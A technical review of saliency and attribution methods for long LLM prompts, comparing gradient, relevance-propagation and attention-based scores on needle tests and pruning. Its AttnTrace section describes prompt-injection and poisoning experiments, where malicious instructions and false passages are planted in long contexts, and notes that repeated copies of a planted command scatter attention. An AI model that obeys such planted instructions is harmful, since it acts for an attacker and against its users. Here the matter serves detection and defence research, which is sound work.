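| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |

Gradient norm does much better here than you would expect from its Hit Ratios. When the model sees only the tenth of the prompt that gradient norm ranks highest, it answers 41.0% of the questions correctly, against 3.6% for the naive baseline. Removing half the tokens instead of a tenth lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. A method can therefore rank tokens usefully even if its scores are close to chance when measured by share. When the model keeps only 5% of the tokens, however, accuracy falls to 10.1% with gradient norm, compared with 36.2% with AT2.

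The two tests also rank the methods differently. TDD had a higher Hit Ratio than gradient norm in every single-token comparison, often by a factor of two or more. In the pruning test, TDD did worse than gradient norm on all three models once half the tokens were gone, by one to three points at 50% and 90% pruning. This is weak evidence about the two methods, because the gap is small and the pruning experiments used different models from the needle experiments. But it suggests that researchers should not choose a method for shortening prompts by its Hit Ratio.

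Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they protected the question from deletion in the pruning experiment. They call the task multiple-choice, but the naive baseline falls to 0%, well below what guessing among a few options would give. The model must have stopped producing usable answers, which could easily happen if most of the question was gone. In that case, a method could beat the naive baseline simply by giving high scores to the end of the prompt. A second baseline that keeps the first and last tokens would show how much of the 41.0% comes from position alone. The accuracy figures also combine prompts of all lengths, so they can't show whether the rankings get worse as prompts grow.

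### Recent needle tests scored by rank

More recent work on attribution has moved towards ranks. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the task as context traceback, which means finding the sentences or passages that contributed most to a given output. A user who wants such a list doesn't need to know what percentage of the score each passage has. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on six needle tasks of 100 examples each. It selects the 10% of eligible tokens with the highest scores and measures recall, the fraction of the planted sentences that the selection recovers. On Qwen3-8B, its recall is between 5.67 and 24.33 percentage points higher than that of FlashTrace, an earlier method.

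A random selection of 10% of the tokens recovers about 10% of the evidence at any prompt length, so recall is easier to compare across lengths than the Hit Ratio. But the selection grows with the prompt. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens it contains 1,000, and a user who has to read all of them saves less time than a high recall suggests.

High recall also doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful. Liang and colleagues report RISE, a deletion score that is low if the probability of the response falls quickly when one removes the highest-ranked tokens first. On the three tasks that ask for several keys at once, DeltaTrace finds more of the planted sentences than FlashTrace but has worse RISE values (0.072 against 0.068 for two keys, 0.145 against 0.113 for four, and 0.429 against 0.352 for eight). The difference is tiny for two keys but substantial for four and eight. Either the deletions disturb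 the model in ways that have little to do with missing evidence, or the answer key leaves out text that the model uses.

### Does distractor text have no effect?

The assumption that distractor text has no influence on the answer can't be literally true. Every distractor token enters the softmax that sets the attention weights, so it reduces the weight available for the needle, and it shifts the position of every later token.

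The effect on answers can be large, but it depends on the model. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, a 2026 paper on retrieval in long contexts, several models became considerably worse as the text around the facts grew, while Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 remained stable. Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on questions that required an inference dropped to nearly 50% when the facts lay in the middle of the context. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that models also have more difficulty finding the relevant text when it is shorter.

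For prompts that the model answers correctly, the error in the answer key may still be small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability of "Yin" is 0.98 with the distractor text and 0.999 without it, and that removing the needle changes the log probability by 10. Removing the distractor text changes it by only 0.02, so that text should get roughly 0.2% of the score, but the maps give it 80% or more. The assumption behind the answer key would have to be badly wrong to account for maps like these. A simple test would be to delete the distractor text, or replace it with other text of the same length, and record the probability of the answer. Zhang and colleagues report only that the answers were correct.

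The Hit Ratio also loses the direction and size of the distractor text's effect when it turns every map into shares. If distractor text makes "Yin" less likely, a faithful signed method should give that text a negative score. Liang and colleagues define scores that can do this. They mask the chosen part of the prompt, measure the change in the log-probability of the response, and divide that change among the tokens, with negative values for tokens that lower the probability. The scores add up to the measured change and are not rescaled to sum to 1. The total for the distractor text therefore estimates how much that text raised or lowered the response's log-probability, which a direct test can check.

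Researchers have also treated score on the background as a finding about the model. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) divided the average score outside an object's bounding box by the average score inside it, which is the inverse of contrast. They took a high value as a sign that the classifier relied on context. One older type of classifier recognized boats largely by the water below them. Before drawing such conclusions, they replaced image regions with noise and confirmed that the high-scoring regions affected the prediction more than random ones.

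Zhang and colleagues' test counts the same pattern as an error of the saliency method. This interpretation is much more plausible for a ferry timetable and a password than for water and a boat, but it still needs checking. Arras and colleagues could be more confident about their images because they generated the scenes and put every object on the same plain grey surface. An essay about a weekend in Maine is a far more varied background, with names, quotation marks and nouns that could compete with the password.

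### How misleading a diluted map is

The Hit Ratio still matters to users despite dilution. Zhang and colleagues call current tools potentially "actively misleading" in long contexts, which is a reasonable concern for someone looking at a heat map of the whole prompt. In AT2's maps for Mistral at 10,000 tokens, distractor text has 17 times as much score as relevant text. If only 2% of the distractor tokens are as dark as the average relevant token, the map has about 200 dark tokens in the wrong places, compared with 72 relevant tokens in total. The reader doesn't know which tokens are relevant and will probably find some explanation for many of the 200.

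Shares also matter when software adds up token scores to rank passages. If the average distractor token scores 1 and the contrast is 5, a 17-token needle totals 85. An ordinary 200-token paragraph totals 200 and ranks higher, so the software would cite the wrong paragraph even though the average needle token scores five times as high as a distractor token. Ranking by average score per token avoids this mistake, but it can put a two-word heading first because of one high score.

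For these uses, the decline in the Hit Ratio is a real problem, because a long prompt needs much higher contrast than a short one to be equally readable. But the data are not enough to show a collapse in accuracy. The user would need a better method if accuracy had fallen, but if the scores are merely diluted, it may be enough to hide everything below a threshold or show only the ten highest-scoring sentences.

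### What a fuller report would contain

The clearest improvement would be to score the needle separately from the system prompt and the question. Arras and colleagues similarly compared each map with two answer keys, one with only the object in question and one with every object in the picture. Random scores give the following results for a needle of 17 tokens.

| Measure | Chance at 1,000 tokens | Chance at 10,000 tokens |
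|---|---|---|
| Needle's share of the total score | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Average needle token divided by average distractor token | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the highest needle token | about 56th | about 556th |
| Needle tokens found in the top 10% | 10% | 10% |

The measures complement one another. A low share with a high needle contrast suggests dilution. A high contrast with a poor rank means some distractor tokens have extreme scores even though the average distractor score is low. If the share is high only when the system prompt and question count as relevant, the method probably favours the ends of the prompt. Publishing results for each needle depth would help confirm this.

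Error bars should reflect variation between prompts. Researchers could place the same needle in 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens of text and calculate how its contrast and rank change between lengths. They should keep only the needles that the model retrieves at all three lengths, so that the longest prompts don't have a larger share of easy cases.

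## Gradient-based methods

In Zhang and colleagues' test, gradient norm and gradient × input had the lowest contrast at almost every length. Both methods compute a score from the same gradient, but in different ways.

### From a gradient to a score

Let f be the output that the map should explain, usually the logit or probability of one token, and let e_i be the embedding of token i. The gradient g_i = ∂f/∂e_i is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, with one number for each direction in which the embedding can move. Gradient norm takes the length of this list as the score:

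s_i = ‖g_i‖

Gradient × input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, so its scores can be negative:

s_i = g_i · e_i

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline b, often a set of zero vectors, to the actual embeddings e, and averages the gradient along the way:

s_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + t(e − b)) dt

Integrated-gradients scores add up to f(e) − f(b), the difference between the output for the prompt and for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 30, which made the method about 29 times slower than gradient × input.

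The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows how the scores differ. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, its value is 4. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 1, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁, or 4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages each gradient along the line (4t, t), as t goes from 0 to 1, and multiplies the average by the input. The gradient for x₁ is t, which averages 1/2, so its score is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The gradient for x₂ is 4t, which averages 2, so its score is 1 × 2 = 2.

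| Score | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fall in f when the input becomes 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Gradient norm ranks x₂ four times as high, although setting either input to zero has the same effect, because it ignores the size of the inputs. Gradient × input matches the effect of removal, but only because this function is linear in each input while the other stays fixed. Its scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients scores add up to the output, but each is half the effect of removal. No method's scores could both match the removal effects and add up to the output here, because the removal effects add up to 8 and the output is 4.

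### Small changes and missing tokens

A gradient measures the effect of moving the embedding of "Yin" a tiny distance, but a user usually wants to know what would happen without the word. Gradient × input estimates the effect of reducing the embedding to zero by assuming that the slope stays constant, which it does not in an LLM. Reducing the embedding to zero also leaves a zero vector in the place of "Yin", whereas deleting the token shifts every later token by one position.

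The estimate can be very poor when a function saturates, meaning that it has levelled off and barely responds to small changes. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is σ(12x − 4), where x is 1 if the needle is present and 0 if it is missing. The probability is 0.9997 with the needle and 0.018 without it. The gradient at x = 1 is 12 × σ(8) × (1 − σ(8)), or about 0.004. Gradient × input therefore gives the needle a score of 0.004, although removing it lowers the probability by 0.98.

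Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the probability of "Yin" was presumably close to saturation at 1 in many of them. If every token acts through the same sigmoid, this saturation doesn't explain the low Hit Ratios, because it shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, and scaling the scores to sum to one cancels that factor. Researchers can also avoid this kind of saturation by explaining the logit instead of the probability.

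Saturation distorts the shares when it affects the needle more than the distractor text. For example, a model might output 10σ(12x − 4) + 0.1y, where x is the needle, y is a distractor, and both equal 1. Gradient × input scores the needle at 0.04 and the distractor at 0.1, so the distractor gets 71% of the total. But removing the needle would lower the output by 9.8, and removing the distractor by 0.1. Integrated gradients gives exactly these values because the line it integrates along crosses the steep part of the curve.

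Attention could produce the same distortion in an LLM. Once the needle has nearly all the attention weight in a head, a small change to its key vector barely alters that weight. How often this happens in needle prompts is an open question. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line, is not a reliable fix, since it did poorly in most of Sun and colleagues' settings.

### Why long prompts might make gradients worse

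Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient methods rely on local linear approximations, "potentially accumulating errors" over the many layers of a transformer. This is a conjecture that they don't support with measurements. Such errors could make a saliency map poor at every prompt length, but they wouldn't by themselves make it worse as the prompt grows, because the number of layers stays the same.

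Some indirect evidence suggests that gradients get worse in bigger models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested explanations of Mamba, a type of model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They masked tokens from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, then in the reverse order, and measured the difference between the areas under the two output-logit curves. A good map gives a large positive difference, and a random one gives roughly zero. When the models classified short biographies by medical occupation, gradient × input scored 0.200 with 130 million parameters, −0.634 with 1.4 billion and −1.434 with 2.8 billion. Scores on film reviews did not decline steadily with model size. The large negative values suggest that the ranking was partly reversed, since random noise would push the result towards zero.

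The effect of taking norms is easier to establish because it follows from arithmetic. The absolute values of random noise add up in proportion to the number of distractor tokens, whereas signed noise scores, which can be negative, largely cancel. With a standard deviation of 1, the signed scores typically add up to around 32 for 1,000 tokens and 100 for 10,000, compared with about 800 and 8,000 for the absolute values. Noise also accumulates in the norm of each token's gradient. An embedding in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so noise of 0.01 in each number of the gradient produces a norm of 0.64, even if the noise has no consistent direction.

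It is still unclear how much of the distractor score in real maps is noise of this kind. Gradient × input keeps the signs, yet it did only slightly better than gradient norm on Mistral at 10,000 tokens and worse on LLaMA at 4,000. However, the treatment of negative scores is unreported, and taking absolute values before scaling would have removed any benefit from cancellation.

### Do distant tokens lose influence?

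Another possibility is that the output becomes less sensitive to tokens far from the end of the prompt. The idea comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that a node may have to compress information from an exponentially growing neighbourhood into a fixed-size vector, so some of it gets lost. Researchers call this over-squashing.

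Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, applied the idea to LLMs. They derived an upper limit on the gradient of the final vector at the last position, y_n, with respect to the embedding of token i, v_i. In simplified notation,

‖∂y_n / ∂v_i‖ ≤ C × Σ over paths (product of the weights along the path)

Each path goes from position i to the last position n, staying in place or moving forward at each layer. A step's weight is the attention weight between its two positions divided by a constant, plus 1 if the path stays in place. C is another constant.

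The derivation replaces the effect of each normalization layer with a constant and assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the input. Barbero and colleagues note that a more complicated derivation could avoid both simplifications. The second is a serious limitation for saliency. In a needle prompt, the model uses the question to locate the needle through the attention weights, so fixing those weights leaves out part of the question's influence.

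The theorem also doesn't show that distant tokens fade. In a model with three layers and a prompt of five tokens, there are 15 paths from the first token to the last position, three from the fourth token and only one from the fifth. Because the sum has more terms for early tokens, Barbero and colleagues conclude that information from those tokens has more opportunity to survive. When they asked Gemini 1.5 to copy the single zero from a long string of ones, it did considerably better if the zero came first. When the zero came last, the model began answering "one" once the string reached about 300 digits.

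An upper limit doesn't show how large the gradient is, and Barbero and colleagues leave measuring over-squashing directly to future work. Their result allows for a general loss of sensitivity in long prompts. In one limiting case, they choose the constants so that the limits for all tokens add to 1, which makes the average limit at 10,000 tokens a tenth of what it is at 1,000. But a loss that reduced every token's sensitivity by the same factor would disappear when the scores are scaled to sum to 1. The contrast would fall only if the needle lost more sensitivity than the distractor text, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

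### Higher scores at both ends

Measured gradients depend on position, but they do not simply decline with distance. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri et al., 2026) gave models 50 worked examples followed by a test question. Ten examples illustrated the rule the model needed, such as choosing the adjective from three words, and the other 40 were distractors about numbers. The researchers shuffled the examples into 30 random orders and calculated gradient norms for the answer's logit. Shuffling separates the effect of position from that of content, because the same example appears early in some prompts and late in others.

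The scores formed a U shape, higher near the beginning and end than in the middle. This was true of two ordinary LLMs, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and of two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which fill in masked tokens and can use text on both sides of them. The diffusion models had somewhat flatter curves, particularly in their base versions.

Some of this may reflect how the models use the prompt. Barbero and colleagues think that early tokens benefit from more paths to the output, while late tokens benefit because training teaches a model that recent text usually matters most. Similar research reported by MIT News in 2025 found that models with more attention layers use earlier parts of the input more often. *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias* (Qiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) links a U shape in attention weights to the initial token and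 proposes rescaling that token's weight to improve how models process long texts.

For ordinary LLMs, accuracy often follows a U shape as well, so the gradients could be faithful. But when Piskorz and colleagues moved the ten relevant examples together as a block, the diffusion models' accuracy fell steadily with distance from the question and didn't recover at the beginning of the prompt, where the gradients rose. This mismatch could be an error of the method, but the comparison is imperfect because the relevant examples were in one block in the accuracy test and scattered in the gradient test. A token can also influence the answer without improving it. An early example about numbers might lead the model to the wrong rule, and a high score for that example would then be correct.

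Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found that saliency scores can vary with position in a way that agrees with the model's behaviour. They tested 21 LLMs on multiple-choice reading questions, placing the passage either before or after the question and answer options. With the passage first, it received 79.7% of the total gradient × input score, and average accuracy was 69.3%. With the passage last, its share fell to 33.5% and accuracy to 54.5%. Leaving the passage out gave almost the same accuracy as putting it last, so the models were making little use of it there.

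The explanation is that a token in an LLM can draw only on earlier tokens, so if the options come before the passage, their vectors contain no information from it. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 42.5%. A method that gave the passage the same share in both orders would therefore have been misleading.

The agreement is only rough, however. A passage that has almost no effect on accuracy still receives a third of the score when it comes last. Gradient × input may overstate its influence, or the passage may change the probabilities of the options without changing the model's answer. The passages were also short, with average lengths of about 70 to 305 tokens across the four datasets.

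A similar removal test would help to interpret the U shape. Researchers could move one example through the prompt, delete it at each position, and compare the change in the answer's logit with the gradient score. If deletion has a large effect at both ends, the U shape reflects how the model uses the prompt, but if it has little effect at the beginning, the gradient scores overstate the example's importance there.

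### Repairing the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to correct gradient × input inside the model. It passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation, which gradient × input often violates.

A normalization layer divides a vector h by a measure of its size, r(h), so its output is h / r(h), apart from learned scaling. Doubling h also doubles r(h), which leaves the output unchanged. The sum of gradient × input over the entries of h measures the effect of scaling h, so this sum is zero. Transformers normalize the final vector just before they compute the logits, so the scores for the unnormalized vector add up to zero even if the logit is 20. LRP treats r(h) as a constant during the backward pass, which makes the scores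 add up to 20.

Attention causes a related problem. A head multiplies attention weights by vectors that carry information from each token, and both depend on the prompt. As with x₁x₂, gradient × input counts the effects of both factors, and the softmax that produces the weights adds further terms that don't sum to the output. One solution is to treat the attention weights as constants too. Ali and colleagues developed conservative rules for transformers in 2022, and Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP, a version designed around attention, in 2024.

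The words "What is the password" help the model partly by directing attention to the needle. A backward pass that holds the attention weights constant leaves this effect out of their saliency scores. The needle itself may still score highly because its information passes through the attention head.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adapted LRP to Mamba as MambaLRP. Mamba updates its running summary at each token using coefficients that depend on the token, and MambaLRP treats these coefficients as constants. Mamba also multiplies pairs of vectors that both depend on the input. Gradient × input doubles the total at this step, just as it gave 8 instead of 4 for x₁x₂, so MambaLRP halves the scores. For x₁x₂ this would give 2 and 2, which add up to the output of 4, but removing either input would reduce the output by 4. Scores that conserve the output therefore may not predict the effect of removing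 a token.

The repairs improved scores on the masking test. On the medical biographies with the largest Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 7.083, compared with 1.937 for integrated gradients and −1.434 for gradient × input. On film reviews with the smallest model, dropping the rule for the running summary reduced MambaLRP's score from 1.978 to 0.577, while dropping either of two other rules had much less effect. MambaLRP was also about as fast as gradient × input. These texts were short, so the results don't establish how well the repairs work in long prompts.

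### Relevance propagation on longer prompts

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran their needle test on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They stopped at 2,048 because the model had been fine-tuned at that length. They measured explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which is based on whether the two highest-scoring tokens include the passkey's position. They chose two because the highest score usually went to the token immediately before the answer, and the passkey usually came second.

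MambaLRP did much better than chance on this test; two tokens picked at random from 2,048 would almost never include the passkey. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the measure only for MambaLRP, so we can't tell how much the repairs helped. Gradient × input might also have put the passkey among its top two tokens, since the haystack was a few simple sentences repeated many times.

One example shows how the measure can reveal a correct answer drawn from the wrong source. The prompt contained the passkey 6300 and, elsewhere, an instruction to pass the key to room 6300. The model gave the right number, but MambaLRP assigned the score to the room number. An ordinary retrieval test would have counted this as a success. The example would be more convincing if the researchers had deleted the room number and checked whether the answer changed, because low retrieval accuracy can come from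 either the model or the saliency map.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied relevance propagation to 127 prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. The prompts had no planted answer and asked models to summarize Wikipedia text. For Mamba and Llama-3, most of the highest-scoring tokens were near the end of the prompt, but some were thousands of tokens earlier. When Mamba wrote that an album came out in 1972, the high scores fell on earlier dates in the text. Llama-2's high scores were spread more evenly, but beyond its limit of 4,096 tokens it produced nonsense, and the scores fell mostly on line breaks and the start-of-text marker. Those scores may accurately reflect the model's failure.

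These results show that relevance propagation (LRP) can run on prompts of this length and sometimes picks out sensible distant tokens, but they don't measure what share of the score goes to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues list LRP among the gradient-based methods but didn't test it, so the near-chance Hit Ratios of gradient norm and gradient × input shouldn't be taken as evidence against LRP.

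## Attention-based methods

The simplest attention-based methods average the attention weights of all heads. AT2, which did best of the six existing methods on Mistral, gives some heads more influence than others.

### Averaged attention and rollout

If a(i, j) is the attention weight of position j for position i, the output of an attention head at position i is

o_i = Σ_j a(i, j) v_j

where v_j is the value vector, which holds the information that position j passes on. Averaged attention uses only the weights. It scores token j by its mean weight over all M heads in all layers,

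s_j = (1 / M) Σ_h a_h(n, j)

where n is the position from which the model produces the answer. For an answer of several tokens, the method also averages over those tokens.

In the upper layers, however, the vector at position j already contains information from other tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace that information back to its origin. It averages the heads within each layer into one matrix of weights, then multiplies the matrices. For a model with two layers, the scores are the last row of A₂A₁.

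Suppose a prompt consists of "Yin", a full stop and a final token from which the model answers. The table gives invented weights and the scores calculated from them.

| | "Yin" | Full stop | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, weights for the full stop | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Layer 1, weights for the final token | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, weights for the final token | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
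| Averaged attention | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rollout | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rollout with residual correction | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

In layer 1, most of the full stop's information comes from "Yin", and in layer 2, most of the final token's information comes from the full stop. Averaged attention doesn't account for this indirect route and ranks "Yin" last. Rollout adds up the three routes from "Yin" to the final position (0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) and ranks "Yin" first.

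The last row of the table accounts for residual connections. A layer adds the heads' output to the vector already at a position, so the position keeps some of its earlier content. Rollout normally handles this by averaging each matrix with the identity matrix, as if every position kept exactly half. In the example, that assumption alone puts "Yin" last again. The true proportion varies, and the attention weights don't show it.

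Multiplying the matrices also favours early tokens. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so any weight that reaches the first token stays there. If all three positions divide their attention equally among the tokens available to them, rollout without the correction gives the tokens 61%, 28% and 11%. With the correction and 32 layers, as in LLaMA-2-7B, the first token gets more than 99.9%. This bias probably explains why Jin and colleagues found that rollout scores depend mostly on position.

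### What the weights leave out

Neither method accounts for the value vectors. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a full stop whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to "Yin", whose value vector has length 5. The full stop contributes a vector of length 0.06 and "Yin" contributes one of length 1, but the map shows the full stop as three times as important.

Later layers can also amplify or cancel what a head contributes, and the attention weights don't reflect this. The map therefore doesn't depend on which token the model picks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". The model probably attends to text that is relevant to both words, and its weights at that position are the same whichever word it outputs, whereas the gradient is different for each word.

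Averaging attention weights across heads hides differences between them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini a football report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

Averaging attention across heads can easily hide the few that are useful. If ten of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 heads put all their weight on a 17-token needle and the rest spread theirs evenly over the prompt, the needle receives only 2.7% of the averaged attention in a 1,000-token prompt and 1.1% in a 10,000-token prompt.

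### Softmax dilution

Long prompts affect individual heads too, because every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the relevant token's logit (here q · k / √d, the number that enters the softmax) exceeds the logits of all other tokens by m, and the others are equal. Its weight among n tokens is

a = e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

If one token's attention score is 5 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal, softmax gives it 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 1.5% among 10,000. To get half the weight among n tokens, it needs a lead of ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000.

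This is the equation for the Hit Ratio with a single relevant token and a contrast of e^m. The relevant token still has 148 times the weight of any other token at both lengths, so its share falls but its rank doesn't. A saliency map is diluted only when someone adds up the scores, whereas softmax dilution happens inside the model. At the longer length, the relevant token's value vector makes up 1.5% of the head's mixture instead of 13%, so its lower share may be partly faithful.

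In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that if the gap between a head's largest and smallest logit never exceeds δ, every attention weight lies between e^−δ / n and e^δ / n, where n is the number of tokens. Each weight therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also showed that a transformer's logits stay within fixed limits if its vocabulary is finite and its layers are continuous functions. The result applies to heads that use an ordinary softmax over the whole prompt, but not to heads with a fixed window or to "hard" attention, which selects a token outright.

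The prompt length at which a head loses its focus depends on the gap δ, so the theorem doesn't give a single figure. When Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the gap averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. With a gap of 5.7, no token can get more than about 7% of the weight at 4,000 tokens, or 3% at 10,000. A head with a gap of 14.8 could still put over 99% of its weight on one token at 10,000 tokens. Because the limit is severe for a typical head but almost irrelevant for the sharpest ones, this is another reason not to average heads.

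The same researchers trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% for sets of 16 items, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. This test is extreme because the largest sets were about a thousand times the size of any in training, whereas LLMs train on long texts. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, the model found the password, so presumably at least a few heads kept enough attention weight on it.

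### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Models often learn to put the excess on a token that is always present, usually the first one, which is called an attention sink. The sink's value vector tends to be short, so the head adds little to the output, but the sink still gets a high score when attention is averaged. Sinks therefore raise the Hit Ratio when they are in the system prompt and lower it when they are in the distractor text.

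Punctuation marks can also act as sinks, although they may carry information. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence, as in the three-token example above. If they are right, a high score on the full stop after "Yin" points to the correct sentence, even though the token itself looks like a mistake. Their explanation wouldn't justify high scores on full stops in the distractor text, whose sentences contain nothing needed for the answer.

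### AT2

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, learns how much to rely on each head from ablations, or removal experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train it as follows:

1. For an example prompt and the model's response, record each token's attention weight in every head, averaged over the tokens of the response.
2. Remove a random half of the tokens by masking them from all heads, and record the probability of the same response. Do this 32 times.
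3. Give every head h a coefficient θ_h, and score token i as s_i = Σ_h θ_h a_h(i), where a_h(i) is the weight from step 1.
4. Adjust the coefficients over 2,000 examples so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as closely as possible with the probability of the response, converted to a logit.

Training takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new prompt requires only its attention weights and the stored coefficients, with no ablations. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring took less than half as long as one run of the model and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass. Those times include recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast implementations of attention don't store them.

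The main baseline for AT2 fits separate scores to each prompt and needs at least 32 ablations per prompt to perform about as well. At 32 ablations per prompt, the baseline uses as much compute as AT2's training after roughly 2,000 prompts.

On question answering and news summaries, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text better than gradient norm and averaged attention, and averaged attention was particularly poor on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself. AT2 also helped to shorten prompts. Phi and Llama models answered HotpotQA questions better with only the passages that AT2 ranked highest than with all the passages.

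These results provide little evidence about very long prompts. The general training examples had at most 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens of English, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report averages over prompts of different lengths. They also note that the score treats each token's effect as independent of the others.

AT2 can make good predictions despite a Hit Ratio of under 6% at 10,000 tokens because its training rewards correlation, not a high share of the score on the needle. Suppose only the needle affects the response, AT2 gives it a total score of 600, and each of 10,000 distractor tokens scores 1. The needle then has 5.7% of the score. If the needle and each distractor token are removed independently with probability 1/2, the distractor total has a standard deviation of only 50 (√10,000 / 2), against 300 for the needle's score. The total score of the remaining text therefore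 has a correlation of 0.99 with the presence of the needle. Removing the weak, even background would barely improve the training objective, although that background makes up 94% of the map.

### AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues designed AttnTrace to find the passages, such as hidden instructions in a web page, that caused a harmful output. It keeps the plain average over heads but changes the other steps. It uses the five tokens with the highest weights in each passage instead of averaging over all of them, so that the other tokens don't outweigh a few informative ones.

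Wang and colleagues also address competition between passages. If an attacker plants the same command several times, the copies have similar key vectors and share the attention. With m identical tokens, none can get more than 1/m of the weight, however short the prompt. Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect by planting more copies while keeping the total length constant. The highest weight on any planted token fell steadily. This scattering is distinct from softmax dilution, which comes from length.

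AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, scores the passages in each subset and averages the scores. A subset usually contains fewer copies of a relevant passage, and it is shorter, which counteracts softmax dilution. For a relevant token with a logit lead of 5 over the others, cutting the context from 1,000 tokens to 400 raises its attention weight from 13% to 27%.

The procedure adds some noise because it always divides by 30, even though a passage appears in only about 12 subsets on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Chance differences in the number of appearances can therefore change a passage's score by more than 20%. Dividing by the number of appearances would avoid this.

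The table gives precision (the fraction of the five top-ranked passages that the attacker planted) and seconds per prompt. MuSiQue and NarrativeQA prompts contained a malicious instruction in five random places, and HotpotQA prompts contained false passages among 50 retrieved ones. The single-passage method gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the output. TracLLM searches for influential passages by testing many altered prompts.

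| Method | MuSiQue | Time | NarrativeQA | Time | HotpotQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.05 | 10.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.72 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 4.0 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Single passage | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 5.4 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.96 | 644.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 44.0 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

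AttnTrace has the highest precision on MuSiQue and HotpotQA and ties with TracLLM on NarrativeQA, in a small fraction of TracLLM's time. On planted instructions, it leads the single-passage method only narrowly and takes at least five times as long. AttnTrace is clearly ahead on false passages.

Even averaged attention reaches a precision of 0.77 on MuSiQue, compared with about 0.05 for choosing passages at random. The contexts average about 11,200 words, or some 110 passages of 100 words, and about six of these passages contained planted text. The gradient method performs roughly at chance. These prompts are longer than any in Zhang and colleagues' test.

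AT2 does better than averaged attention on planted instructions but worse on false passages. For false passages, AT2 scores 0.66 on both HotpotQA and another set of questions, while averaged attention scores 0.75 and 0.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important attention heads differ between tasks. If so, AT2's coefficients transfer between tasks less well than its original tests indicated.

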